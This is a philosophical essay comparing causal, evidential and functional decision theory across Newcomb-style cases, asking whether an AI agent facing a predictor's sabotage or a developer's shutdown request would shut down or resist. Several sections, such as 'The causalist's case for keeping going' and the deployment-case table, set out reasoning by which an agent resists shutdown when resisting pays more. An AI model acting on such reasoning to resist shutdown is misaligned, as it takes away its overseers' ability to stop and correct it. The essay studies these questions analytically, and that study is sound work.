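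By Lewis's formula, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so Johnny should press. But his probability of being a psychopath is as low as 1% only because he is about 99% sure that he won't press. Once he decides to press, that probability rises to 90%, and pressing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. (Arntzenius mistakenly prints −80.) Pressing is strong evidence that the button will kill him, though it wouldn't make him a psychopath. Egan considers it plainly irrational to press. He argues that an agent with two options should not choose the one they confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.

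Armendt answers that Egan judges CDT by a recommendation that depended on beliefs Johnny no longer has. (He makes the point about a companion case, in which a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim.) CDT recommends pressing while Johnny believes he is harmless and refraining once he believes he is a psychopath, and each recommendation suits his beliefs at the time. Egan's intuition that Johnny should refrain doesn't settle the matter either, because if Johnny becomes certain that he won't press, he must also be certain that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing is worth 10 again. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* similarly argues that Egan's description of the situation is inconsistent with the one CDT uses to evaluate it, but concedes that CDT can recommend acts that look wrong as soon as the agent has decided on them. Timothy Luke Williamson also defended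 CDT in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe From Psychopaths* (2021).

On Joyce's account, Johnny shouldn't act on the figure of 8.9, because he could get more relevant evidence just by thinking a little longer. If p is his probability of pressing, his probability of being a psychopath is 0.9p and pressing is worth 10 − 99p. That equals 0, the value of not pressing, when p is about 0.10. At this equilibrium either act is permissible, and Johnny will probably not press. Joyce suggests that framing and loss aversion may explain why people feel so sure that pressing is wrong. His reply answers the charge that CDT requires Johnny to press, though it still permits him to, which Egan finds absurd.

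This reply doesn't carry over to shutdown under sabotage. Not pressing, like shutdown, is a safe act with a known value. It remains an option in equilibrium because Johnny has only one risky alternative, which gets worse as he becomes more inclined to choose it. The agent facing sabotage has two risky alternatives, and as plan A gets worse, plan B gets better by the same amount, so the better of the two never falls below 50. Getting CDT to permit shutdown in this case therefore requires something other than more deliberation.

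### The causalist's case for keeping going

A causalist can defend the refusal to shut down. The agent's choice can't change the past forecast, and whatever that forecast was, at least one plan would yield more than shutdown. A friend who could see the forecast would therefore advise the agent to pursue a particular plan, never to shut down. The agent's only problem is that it doesn't know which plan the friend would recommend.

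Further reflection doesn't make shutdown look best either. An agent about to shut down has strong evidence that both plans are half intact, so it expects to give up 10 by shutting down. An agent about to pursue plan A may well regret its choice, but it would then prefer plan B to shutdown. The causalist can therefore admit that shutting down would have been better than plan A and still deny that it was ever the best option.

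The averages, 40 for agents that shut down and 3.75 for those that pursue a plan, come from agents about whom the predictor made different forecasts. A causalist instead compares what one agent would get from each act, given the forecast actually made. An agent forecast to shut down gets 40 if it does so and would have got 50 from either plan.

Arntzenius adds that track records can count against evidentialists as well. Mary bets repeatedly on the same terms as Harry, but before each bet a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose it. If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet pays $2 and the Yankees bet pays $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet loses $1 and the Yankees bet loses $2. An EDT agent therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a causalist who keeps betting on the Yankees makes an average of 70 cents.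 However, Arntzenius has to assume that the causalist has no opinion about which bet she will place, which complicates the comparison. If she knew she was going to bet on the Yankees, she could infer from the announcement which team was going to win.

The causalist's reasoning can also favour an awful act. Schwarz imagines a traveller who must choose between Aleppo, Damascus and Homs, knowing that the god Dionysos has probably foreseen her choice. If he foresaw Aleppo or Damascus, she loses 1 by going to the city he foresaw, nothing by going to the other of those two, and 10 by going to Homs. If he foresaw Homs, she loses 20 by going there and 25 by going to either of the other cities. Homs is the only choice that still looks best once she has made it. Schwarz notes that she could defend it much as causalists defend taking both of Newcomb's boxes, by saying "I wish Dionysos had thought that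 I'm irrational." He doesn't know whether to accept the defence. By choosing Homs, she expects to lose about 20, when she could have expected to lose about 1 by choosing Aleppo or Damascus.

### What a stable theory has to give up

Many critics, including Gallow in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, want a theory whose advice doesn't change as the agent changes its mind about what it will do. Gallow argues that a permission that lapses whenever someone uses it is not a real permission. He also proves that a theory can avoid instability only by giving up a causal version of statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle.

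The principle concerns an event E that the agent's choice cannot affect. Suppose two options are equally rational if E is false. Then one is at least as rational as the other overall if and only if it is at least as rational supposing E is true. Gallow's example is a bet that the world ends tonight. If the world ends, no money changes hands, so someone considering the bet need only ask whether it is a good bet supposing the world goes on. CDT satisfies the principle.

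Gallow calls a theory stable if it can rank the options using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. The ranking must not depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each act. The proof also assumes that an option is irrational if some fixed amount is more than anything it could yield and less than anything any other option could yield. Finally, it assumes that a risk-neutral agent values a gamble the same as receiving its expected amount for certain.

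A case with a predictor and two options, X and Y, illustrates his argument. The predictor has a 0.1 probability of being out of order, whichever option the agent chooses. If it is out of order, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0. Otherwise, it is infallible and has put 1 in whichever option it did not expect the agent to choose.

1. If the predictor is out of order, X is better. If it is working, X and Y are in exactly symmetrical positions, so a stable theory must rank them equally. By the sure-thing principle, X is better overall.
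2. Given that the agent chooses X, the expected payoffs are 0.1 for X and 0.9 for Y. Given that it chooses Y, they are 1 for X and 0 for Y.
3. The principle also lets one add the same number to both payoffs in either pair, or multiply both by the same positive number, without changing the ranking. The reason is that mixing in an event in which both options pay the same has just this effect on a pair, and the principle tells the agent to ignore such an event.
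4. Subtract 0.1 from both payoffs in the first pair and divide by 0.8. The pair becomes 0 for X and 1 for Y, the mirror image of the second pair. X and Y are now symmetrical, so the theory must rank them equally. But step 3 says that the ranking hasn't changed, so X must still be better, which is a contradiction.

In a second proof, Gallow weakens the principle so that it applies only when two options would have exactly the same outcome if E is false. He then needs a stronger assumption, that the agent can discard a hopeless option and choose as if it had never been available. CDT violates that assumption. For example, suppose an agent must choose one of three doors, and an infallible predictor has already predicted her choice. Door P always pays $100, and door X always loses $100. Door Q pays $101 if the predictor expected X and nothing otherwise. Under CDT, an agent who thinks she will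 probably choose X should choose Q, although she knows that anyone who chooses Q gets nothing.

Given the theorem, a causalist can point out that her critics have to abandon a principle most people find obvious. The critics can reply that the principle is doubtful because predictors track the agent's choice.

Stable theories also disagree about whether to shut down. EDT is stable, and agents who follow it shut down under sabotage. Gallow's example of a stable causal theory, which counts an act as rational if some equilibrium gives it a positive probability, rules shutdown out. In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow sketches a third approach, which he favours. It is to choose the option that would give the best news about how much good the choice itself is doing. In the Dionysos problem, going to Homs would indicate that the choice had improved the outcome by 5 compared with going to another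 city, while going to Aleppo would indicate an improvement of 9 compared with going to Homs, so this approach recommends avoiding Homs.

The same test also applies to shutdown and plan A in the sabotage case at r = 0.95. An agent that pursues plan A learns that it has probably done 36.25 worse than if it had shut down, while an agent that shuts down learns that it has done 10 worse than if it had pursued plan A. Shutting down gives the better news of the two, even though the agent still judges its choice by the difference it makes.

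## Functional decision theory: choosing what the decision procedure outputs

Causal decision theorists hold the forecast fixed because the agent's choice can't affect a forecast that has already been made. Functional decision theorists agree that the choice can't cause the forecast, but they don't think this makes the two independent. If the predictor worked out what the agent's decision procedure would output, then the forecast and the choice are results of the same calculation, and an agent that imagines one changing should imagine the other changing too.

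Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent defects, and so does her twin. An FDT agent considers what their shared reasoning should output. The output will be the same in both rooms, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

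### Subjunctive dependence and the formula

Subjunctive dependence links the twins' choices. It holds between two things when both depend on the output of the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If a scribe in Paris copies down the display, what he writes also depends on the sum, so causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, the match is a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

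A predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator. If the model is rough, like a calculator with a fault, the forecast matches the agent's choice less often but still depends on what the agent's procedure outputs.

Soares and Levinstein give FDT a formula with the same shape as CDT's. In the notation used so far, it is:

U(A) = Σᵢ D(Sᵢ & A) × P(Sᵢ | do(F = A))

F is the output of the agent's decision procedure, given its beliefs, its preferences and what it has observed. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value, updates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest alone. To use it, the agent needs a diagram of what depends on what, and an FDT agent's diagram includes subjunctive dependence as well as causation. Soares and Levinstein's slogan for FDT is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." In Pearl's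 version of CDT, the agent instead applies the operator to its physical act, and in a prediction problem no arrow runs from the act to the forecast.

The diagram also shows how FDT differs from EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, no arrow runs from the agent's procedure to the lesion, because a lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning. An FDT agent therefore assigns the same probability to cancer whether it imagines smoking or abstaining, and it smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares defend treating lesions and predictors differently by considering what a CDT agent would agree to in advance. It would bind itself to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, but it would have no reason to bind itself not to smoke, since that wouldn't lower its risk of cancer.

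### Sabotage by a predictor that models the agent

Suppose the predictor in the sabotage case models the agent's procedure and r is 0.95. If the procedure outputs plan A, then with probability 0.95 the model will too, and the predictor will have spoiled plan A. The values are the same as under EDT, 3.75 for each plan and 40 for shutdown, so the FDT agent shuts down.

FDT avoids two of the difficulties EDT had with this case. An EDT agent can't evaluate the plans once it is certain that it will shut down, but an FDT agent can still set F to "plan A" to see what would follow. Self-knowledge doesn't undermine shutdown either, as long as the predictor modelled the whole procedure. Noticing an inclination to shut down gives the agent evidence about the forecast, but a different output would still have gone with a different forecast.

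### Sabotage by a predictor that uses a correlate

FDT's verdict changes if the predictor relies on something that is only correlated with the choice. Soares and Levinstein imagine a Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. An FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because her eye colour doesn't depend on what her decision procedure outputs.

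In the sabotage case, suppose the predictor looks only at the make of the agent's hardware. There are three equally common makes. Past agents have mostly pursued plan A on the first make, pursued plan B on the second, and shut down on the third, so forecasts based on the make alone have been right 95% of the time. An agent that knew its make would know the forecast, and under all three theories it would pursue a plan that the predictor hadn't spoiled. So suppose also that the agent doesn't know its make.

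For an EDT agent, choosing plan A is then strong evidence that it runs on the first make and that the plan is ruined. The plan is still worth 3.75, so the agent shuts down. An FDT agent assigns the same probabilities to the makes whichever output it considers. Each forecast has a probability of one third, so each plan is worth 50 and the agent keeps running.

Whether the FDT agent or the EDT agent does better depends on why the make correlates with the choice. If the make influenced past agents in a way that doesn't affect an FDT agent, the FDT agent will average 50, and the EDT agent will have given up 10 for the sake of good news. But the FDT agent values the two plans equally, so something has to break the tie. If a hardware quirk breaks it in favour of the plan the predictor expects, agents on the first two makes get nothing and agents on the third get 50, for an average of about 17,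 much less than the 40 from shutdown. The agent can avoid this by settling the tie within its procedure, for example by always taking plan A.

Soares and Levinstein discuss a similar problem in Murder Lesion, a case from Joyce. Someone is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10, missing −30 and not shooting 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes them miss, and most people who shoot have the lesion. Soares and Levinstein suppose that the lesion makes certain automatic responses more likely, and that the agent's reasoning matters only when no automatic response takes over. In those cases the agent still has a 20% chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and the FDT agent shoots. They accept that agents who shoot may do worse on average than those who don't, but attribute this to factors that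 no decision theory controls. This means FDT's defenders can't rely on average payoffs alone.

An agent may not know how the predictor works. Suppose it assigns probability m to the predictor having run an exact model of its procedure, and 1 − m to its having read the make of the hardware. A plan is then worth 50(1 − m), which is less than the 40 from shutting down once m exceeds 0.2. An FDT agent can therefore shut down even if it thinks the predictor probably relied only on a correlate such as the hardware.

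### Complying after the request has arrived

In the deployment case, FDT differs from both EDT and CDT once the request to shut down arrives. An agent following EDT or CDT treats the developer's forecast as settled and resists. An FDT agent uses the request to identify which output it is choosing, namely its procedure's response to such a request. It then evaluates that response everywhere it matters, including in the developer's forecast.

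Complying is therefore worth 60r and resisting 100(1 − r), the same values an EDT agent assigns when it doesn't yet know the forecast. The FDT agent complies whenever r exceeds 0.625, and it still complies when the request arrives. At r = 0.95, it complies because 57 is greater than 5, although it knows that it is running and that resisting now would yield 100.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The first box holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent facing two full boxes values taking only the second at about $990,000 and taking both at about $11,000, so it leaves the $1,000. It thinks that if its procedure responded to full boxes by taking both, it would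 probably be looking at an empty second box. This doesn't require it to believe that its choice affects the past.

The threshold depends on how much the agent gives up. If complying is worth v, an FDT agent complies when r exceeds 100/(100 + v). For the hitchhiker, whose payment leaves her with 99.9, a predictor slightly better than a coin toss is enough. If complying were worth only 10, r would have to exceed about 0.91.

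A blackmail case has a similar threshold. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, at a cost to the victim of $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, and an FDT agent refuses even with the letter in its hand. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and the agent would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, which doesn't fit their own figures.)

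FDT's proponents defend acting this way mainly on the grounds that it gets good results. Unlike a CDT agent, an FDT agent doesn't need to bind itself before the forecast, because it already acts as it would have bound itself to act. It also has no reason to avoid learning the forecast, unlike an EDT agent.

None of this helps a developer who forecasts the agent's choice only from a correlate, such as the make of the hardware. That forecast doesn't depend on the procedure's output, so an FDT agent that receives the request compares 60 with 100 and resists. The table gives the verdicts at r = 0.95.

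| Situation | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, predictor models the procedure | Shut down | Pursue a plan | Shut down |
| Sabotage, predictor reads the make, which the agent doesn't know | Shut down | Pursue a plan | Pursue a plan |
| Deployment, developer models the procedure, forecast unknown | Comply | Resist | Comply |
| Deployment, developer models the procedure, request received | Resist | Resist | Comply |

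### Paying to flee, and climbing Olympus

Yudkowsky and Soares modify *Death in Damascus* so that fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and Death is a perfect predictor. An FDT agent stays in Damascus because it will die either way, and fleeing would also leave it $1,000 poorer. If its decision procedure outputs "stay", Death will be in Damascus, and if it outputs "flee", Death will be in Aleppo.

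A CDT agent that deliberates to Joyce's equilibrium becomes 50.05% confident that it will stay and 49.95% confident that it will flee. If it picks between the cities with those probabilities, it wastes the fare almost half the time, although it knows it will die either way. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the way the agent imagines its alternatives. The agent believes Death is never wrong, yet it weighs each city as if Death might be wrong about this one choice. The FDT agent has no such instability. It also handles the Psychopath Button without deliberating to an equilibrium, on the assumption that being a psychopath depends partly on what one would decide.

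EDT also recommends staying, so this case doesn't tell FDT and EDT apart. What it does is cast doubt on CDT, and Soares and Levinstein strengthen the criticism with Death on Olympus. With the cost of the climb and the conversation with the gods included, the payoffs are:

| The agent's act | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
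| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

In every column, each city has a higher payoff than Olympus. Climbing is therefore causally dominated, meaning that another act does better wherever Death is. A CDT agent goes to one of the cities, where Death is waiting, and gets nothing. An FDT agent recognises that Death will be wherever its procedure sends it, so it compares 0 for either city with 500 for Olympus, and climbs. Death's predictions needn't be perfect. If he is right with probability r, a city has an expected payoff of 1,000(1 − r) and Olympus has one of 500r − (1 − r), so climbing is better once r exceeds about two thirds.

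Shutdown under sabotage is not dominated in this way, because it beats plan A if the predictor expected plan A and beats plan B if the predictor expected plan B. Someone who thinks choosing a dominated act is always irrational could therefore refuse to climb Olympus and still shut down under sabotage.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that dominance is a neutral test. In their view, a causalist who compares acts within a column changes the act but holds fixed the procedure that produces it. That is like imagining a working calculator showing 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum stays 7336. If the forecast changes along with the output, Olympus isn't dominated. But this reply only restates the disagreement, since a causalist thinks the forecast should be held fixed.

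### Schwarz's review

*On Functional Decision Theory* explains why Schwarz advised a philosophy journal to ask for major revisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. The editors rejected the paper. Schwarz also thinks the theory is wrong. In his example, a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people's responses very reliably but not perfectly, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. People who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but this seems irrelevant to him because this person is already being blackmailed.

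A commenter answered that an FDT agent pays if the demand is small enough compared with the blackmailer's error rate. Schwarz correctly replied that one can always make the blackmailer reliable enough that the FDT agent refuses again. If ruin costs $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 once refusers face fewer than one mistaken threat in a million. But he admits that his reaction is "not much of an objection", since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

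Schwarz puts more weight on the claim that FDT agents do better. In the deployment case, agents that comply do much better on average than agents that resist, but among agents that receive the request, those that resist do better. Schwarz thinks it more appropriate to compare agents facing the same decision, however they came to face it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to compare agents across "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz answers that a causalist would deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they haven't defined fairness precisely.

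Schwarz also offers a case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT agents do worse by any measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. An FDT agent in his position therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent would stay childless and be happy. One commenter objected that the father can't have faced the same choice unless the father's existence also depended on his own father's decision. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the man has reason to believe the choice was the same. Another commenter found the comparison unfair because only the FDT agent's existence is at stake. The case is awkward for FDT, but its implications depend on the details about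 the father.

Schwarz would get the benefits of FDT by changing what agents want. A CDT agent with enough pride refuses to pay blackmailers, and they leave it alone. In the deployment case, the corresponding change would be to make the agent value stopping on request at more than 100, so that it complies under all three theories. A defender of FDT objected in the comments that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies. The objection matters for deciding which decision theory is correct, but much less for someone who only wants the agent to stop.

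### Supposing that the procedure gave another output

Logic determines what a fixed procedure outputs for a given input. If it outputs "shut down", supposing that it outputs "plan A" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Philosophers call this a counterpossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions.

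Schwarz raises several difficulties. In mathematics, everything follows from a contradiction, so if the agent's procedure does not output plan A, supposing that it does implies both that the predictor spoiled plan A and that it left plan A alone. If the agent stays certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, its probabilities are no longer coherent. It is also unclear whether an agent that imagines a different output in this problem may hold fixed what its procedure outputs in others. If it may not, it might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

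Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason without trouble about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and an FDT agent only needs to know how a predictor's forecast would vary with the agent's output. Their formula takes the diagram of dependences as given. This is reasonable when the predictor has an explicit model of the agent, but when the resemblance between predictor and agent is looser, it is unclear what the theory recommends.

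William MacAskill presses this point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. He argues that because most ways of predicting people don't involve running their decision procedure, FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, contrary to what was supposed to motivate it. He also argues that no sharp line separates a physical process that merely correlates with a choice from a predictor that models it, so FDT must switch its advice at some arbitrary point as one gradually turns into the other.

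Soares and Levinstein take a broader view of what counts as a model. Their Death may look the agent up in an appointment book without knowing how she reasons, and they still treat his location as depending on her decision procedure, provided that she considers the book reliable. But the predictor who looks at eye colour is reliable too. The difference seems to be that the book would have had a different entry if the agent were going to decide otherwise, and FDT still needs a theory of such counterfactuals.

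MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which procedure a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. Depending on how one interprets the display, the calculator either computes something different or computes the same thing but uses the sign differently.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* responds to both critics by dropping the question of when two procedures are the same. An agent starts from CDT's recommendation and looks for a match between its own decisions and something else in the world. It can test for a match with ordinary methods such as randomised trials, and it may relabel inputs and outputs, so the foreign calculator matches the ordinary one. The agent then acts on a match if it expects to do better that way than by following CDT. On this view, it is not a problem that the advice switches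 as predictors become more sophisticated, because a usable match does appear at some point.

However, this test fails in the sabotage case if applied literally. A CDT agent expects at least 50 from its preferred plan, and shutdown is worth only 40, so the pragmatic agent would stay with the plan and probably get nothing. It would reach FDT's verdict only if it also used the match to revalue CDT's recommendation.

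### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known counterexample is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that she would take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. It wrote her a note explaining that it had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

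CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left and burns. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* refines the setup by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. If her procedure outputs Right, she loses $100. If it outputs Left, there is almost certainly no bomb and she loses nothing, though she has a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning. Left is therefore better unless burning to death is worse for her than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

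MacAskill thinks this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows which state she is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most.

Defenders answer that the agent is judging a policy by the one case in which it loses. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the predictor to an extortionist who encrypts a company's data only if they expect the company to pay. A company that refuses to pay will almost never be attacked. If the extortionist makes a mistake, the company suffers a large loss, but the same policy protects it in all the other cases. Some defenders also argue that the agent can't be sure she isn't the simulation, in which case there may be no bomb to hurt her.

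The comparison with extortion explains why someone would want the policy before the predictor acts, but it doesn't show that she should follow it once she can see the bomb and has nothing more to gain by doing so. Critics of FDT can accept everything its defenders say about averages and still advise her to pay the $100.

Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out complying in the deployment case, since the agent knows when the request arrives that resisting yields more. But that agent has already benefited from its policy, because it has been running, whereas in Bomb the policy has failed and following it kills the agent. One could therefore reject the principle because of the hitchhiker case and still think that FDT gives the wrong answer in Bomb. The principle doesn't apply to the sabotage case, because an agent that must choose between the plans and shutdown doesn't know which plan the predictor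 has spoiled.

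## Is refusing the safe option a mistake?

Under sabotage, a CDT agent turns down a sure 40 and usually ends up with nothing, and it can foresee this before it chooses. Causalists accept this but deny that it makes the agent irrational, because the rational choice can do worse on average. Schwarz, for example, says this about taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. To convince a causalist, a critic therefore needs more than the average payoffs.

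### Spencer's argument from two rooms

Spencer argues from preferences between whole decisions. A decision "guarantees" $40 if the agent knows of an option that would yield $40, and "forces" $40 if she knows that every option would. The decision under sabotage guarantees $40. Spencer's Guaranteed Principle is that a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum.

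To defend the principle, he starts with a decision that forces $40. Adding options can't make a rational agent like the decision less, so she likes a decision that merely guarantees $40 at least as much. She also strictly prefers a forced $40 to a forced $35, so she strictly prefers the guaranteed $40 to the forced $35. The principle covers only perfectly rational agents who expect to stay that way. Someone with a brain lesion that makes her pick the worst available option would have good reason to avoid extra options.

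Spencer then describes a case called Two Rooms. An agent who enters Room 1 gets $35. If she enters Room 2, she faces the Frustrater, with its two boxes and its envelope containing $40. The Frustrater has already predicted what she would do in Room 2. Spencer says that an agent "embodies" CDT if she knows that she always chooses an option CDT recommends. His argument runs as follows:

1. By the Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent strictly prefers Room 2.
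2. If CDT is true, a rational agent embodies it. So if CDT is true, an agent who embodies it strictly prefers Room 2.
3. An agent who embodies CDT strictly prefers Room 1.
4. Therefore CDT is false.

The third step holds because she knows that in Room 2 she would take a box. While choosing a room, she can't yet choose a box, so she predicts that later choice as she would any other event, and she predicts that she will pick an empty box. With r at 0.95 and errors split evenly, Room 2 is worth 3.75 to her. Spencer also gives a milder example, in which the agent thinks each box has a 0.4 chance of holding the whole $100 and that, if one does, she has a 0.2 chance of picking it. There is also a 0.2 chance that both boxes hold $50. Room 2 is then worth 8 + 8 + 10 = 26, still less than 35.

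Spencer doesn't criticize the agent for choosing Room 1, since $35 is a good deal for someone who would otherwise pick an empty box. Her mistake is being disposed to pick a box. A rational agent expects to take the envelope, so she doesn't need to protect herself from her own choices.

Causalists already accept that one may pay to bind oneself before Newcomb's predictor acts, because doing so causes the predictor to put the million in the box. That reason doesn't apply in Two Rooms, where the prediction has already been made and entering a room moves no money. A causalist could instead accept that extra options can make a decision worse for a rational agent. But she would then have to say that a perfectly rational agent might pay to escape her own rationality, even though paying doesn't affect what anyone predicted.

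She might also try to choose the room and the box together. CDT would value at least one of "enter Room 2 and take box A" and "enter Room 2 and take box B" at 50 or more, so she would go in. Spencer answers that no such combined option exists, because an agent outside the room can't yet settle what she will do inside.

The Guaranteed Principle also counts against FDT in the deployment case. An agent that has received the shutdown request knows that resisting would yield 100. An FDT agent expects to comply and get 60, so it would prefer to be forced to take 70 (assuming that the developer forecast only its response to the request). Spencer notes that his target is CDT and that people who take one box may reject his principle for the same reasons they reject causal dominance. His argument therefore supports shutting down under sabotage, but it doesn't support complying once the request has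 arrived.

### Taking both boxes without causal dominance

Spencer and Wells would take the envelope from the Frustrater and both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The usual argument for taking both boxes relies on the principle that an agent should never choose a causally dominated act. Spencer and Wells reject this principle, so they need a different argument.

Spencer and Wells's counterexample is the Semi-Frustrater. An agent presses a white or a black button and gets whatever is in the box connected to it. A predictor has put $100 in the box whose button she did not expect the agent to press, and nothing in the other. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. The predictor scanned only half of the agent's brain, so she is right about 90% of right-handed presses but only 50% of left-handed ones. Whatever the boxes hold, pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing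 the same button with the left. But right-handed pressers average $15, while left-handed pressers average $50. Spencer and Wells say that a rational agent uses her left hand.

Spencer and Wells argue that this case differs from Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, people who take only one box tend to face better options, but everyone who faces the Semi-Frustrater chooses in a room that contains exactly $105. People who press with their left hand therefore can't be winning more because their room contains more money, so Spencer and Wells credit them with choosing better.

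The other difference concerns what the agent can know. Spencer and Wells distinguish what she ought to do given all the facts from what it is rational for her to do given what she knows. Suppose the middle of three boxes holds $9, one of the outer boxes holds $10, and the other is empty. Given all the facts, she ought to take the $10, but if she can't tell which box holds it, it is rational for her to take the $9.

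One of the causalist's arguments against shutting down is that a friend who could see the forecast would never advise it. This example weakens that argument, because such a friend would never advise taking the $9 either. The causalist still has her calculation that some plan is always worth at least 50, but the friend's advice gives it no further support.

The actual value of an act is what it would yield. Spencer and Wells hold that an agent must maximise actual value when she has "stable access" to it. She has stable access if she can know which act yields the most, and could still know this after learning that she will choose that act. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes passes this test, but no act passes under sabotage, because the decision is unstable.

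CDT's expected values fail the same test under sabotage, so on this view the agent has no duty to maximise them. That removes an objection to shutting down but doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to do so. Spencer and Wells say that the agent should maximise the most causally detailed expected value to which she has stable access, and they leave developing that theory to other work. Their case for the envelope rests mainly on how obvious the verdict seems. In the deployment case, their rule requires the agent to resist once the request has come, because she then knows that resisting yields the most and would still know it after deciding to resist.

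### A free thousand dollars

Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* argues against CDT without using the Guaranteed Principle. In its example, an agent faces two boxes, one holding $1,000,000 and the other nothing. She can take box A now, take box B now, or take $1,000 now and choose between the boxes in five minutes. Five minutes ago, a brain scan picked up a signal that she would very likely end up taking a particular box, and the experimenters put the million in the other one.

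She loses nothing by accepting the $1,000. People whose signals point to box A accept it as often as people whose signals point to box B, so accepting gives her no information about where the million is. It also doesn't change her chance of ending up with either box, and it can't move the million, which is already in place.

Under CDT, she should still decline. Let c be the chance that she ends up taking the box the scan indicated. If she accepts the $1,000, her expected payoff is 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − c), which is $11,000 when c is 0.99. Her probabilities for the million being in box A and in box B add up to 1, so taking the likelier box now is worth at least $500,000 under CDT. Declining is therefore better whenever c is above 0.501.

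An objector might say that she should accept the money and then take the box she now prefers, since accepting won't change her beliefs and CDT will therefore recommend the same box in five minutes. Ahmed replies that "accept, then take box B" isn't one of her present options. Under CDT, she evaluates taking box B now by holding the scan result fixed, but she has to predict her choice in five minutes, and the likely prediction is that she will take the empty box.

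Two Rooms depends on the same difference between present and future acts. But Spencer also has to assume that the agent knows she will follow CDT later, whereas Ahmed needs only the premise that it is irrational to give up $1,000 when the only effect of taking it would be to make her that much richer. Causalists use almost the same premise to defend taking both of Newcomb's boxes. An earlier version of *Frustration and Delay* makes this point with a fictional game show, where the contestants who refuse the money all follow CDT and almost always go home with nothing.

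The case casts doubt on the value CDT assigns to carrying on, though it can't directly show that an agent should shut down, because it contains no safe option like shutdown. Suppose r is 0.95 and an agent facing sabotage could earn 1 by waiting five minutes before picking a plan. A CDT agent would refuse to wait, because it values some plan at 50 or more now but a plan picked later at about 4. If a short wait would make the agent cut its estimate from 50 to 4, the higher estimate is a poor reason to turn down a sure 40.

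### Selling boxes to a predictable buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) turns the problem into a sale. Two boxes cost $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction has a 0.75 chance of being right. Buying nothing corresponds to shutting down, except that the safe option is now worth $0.

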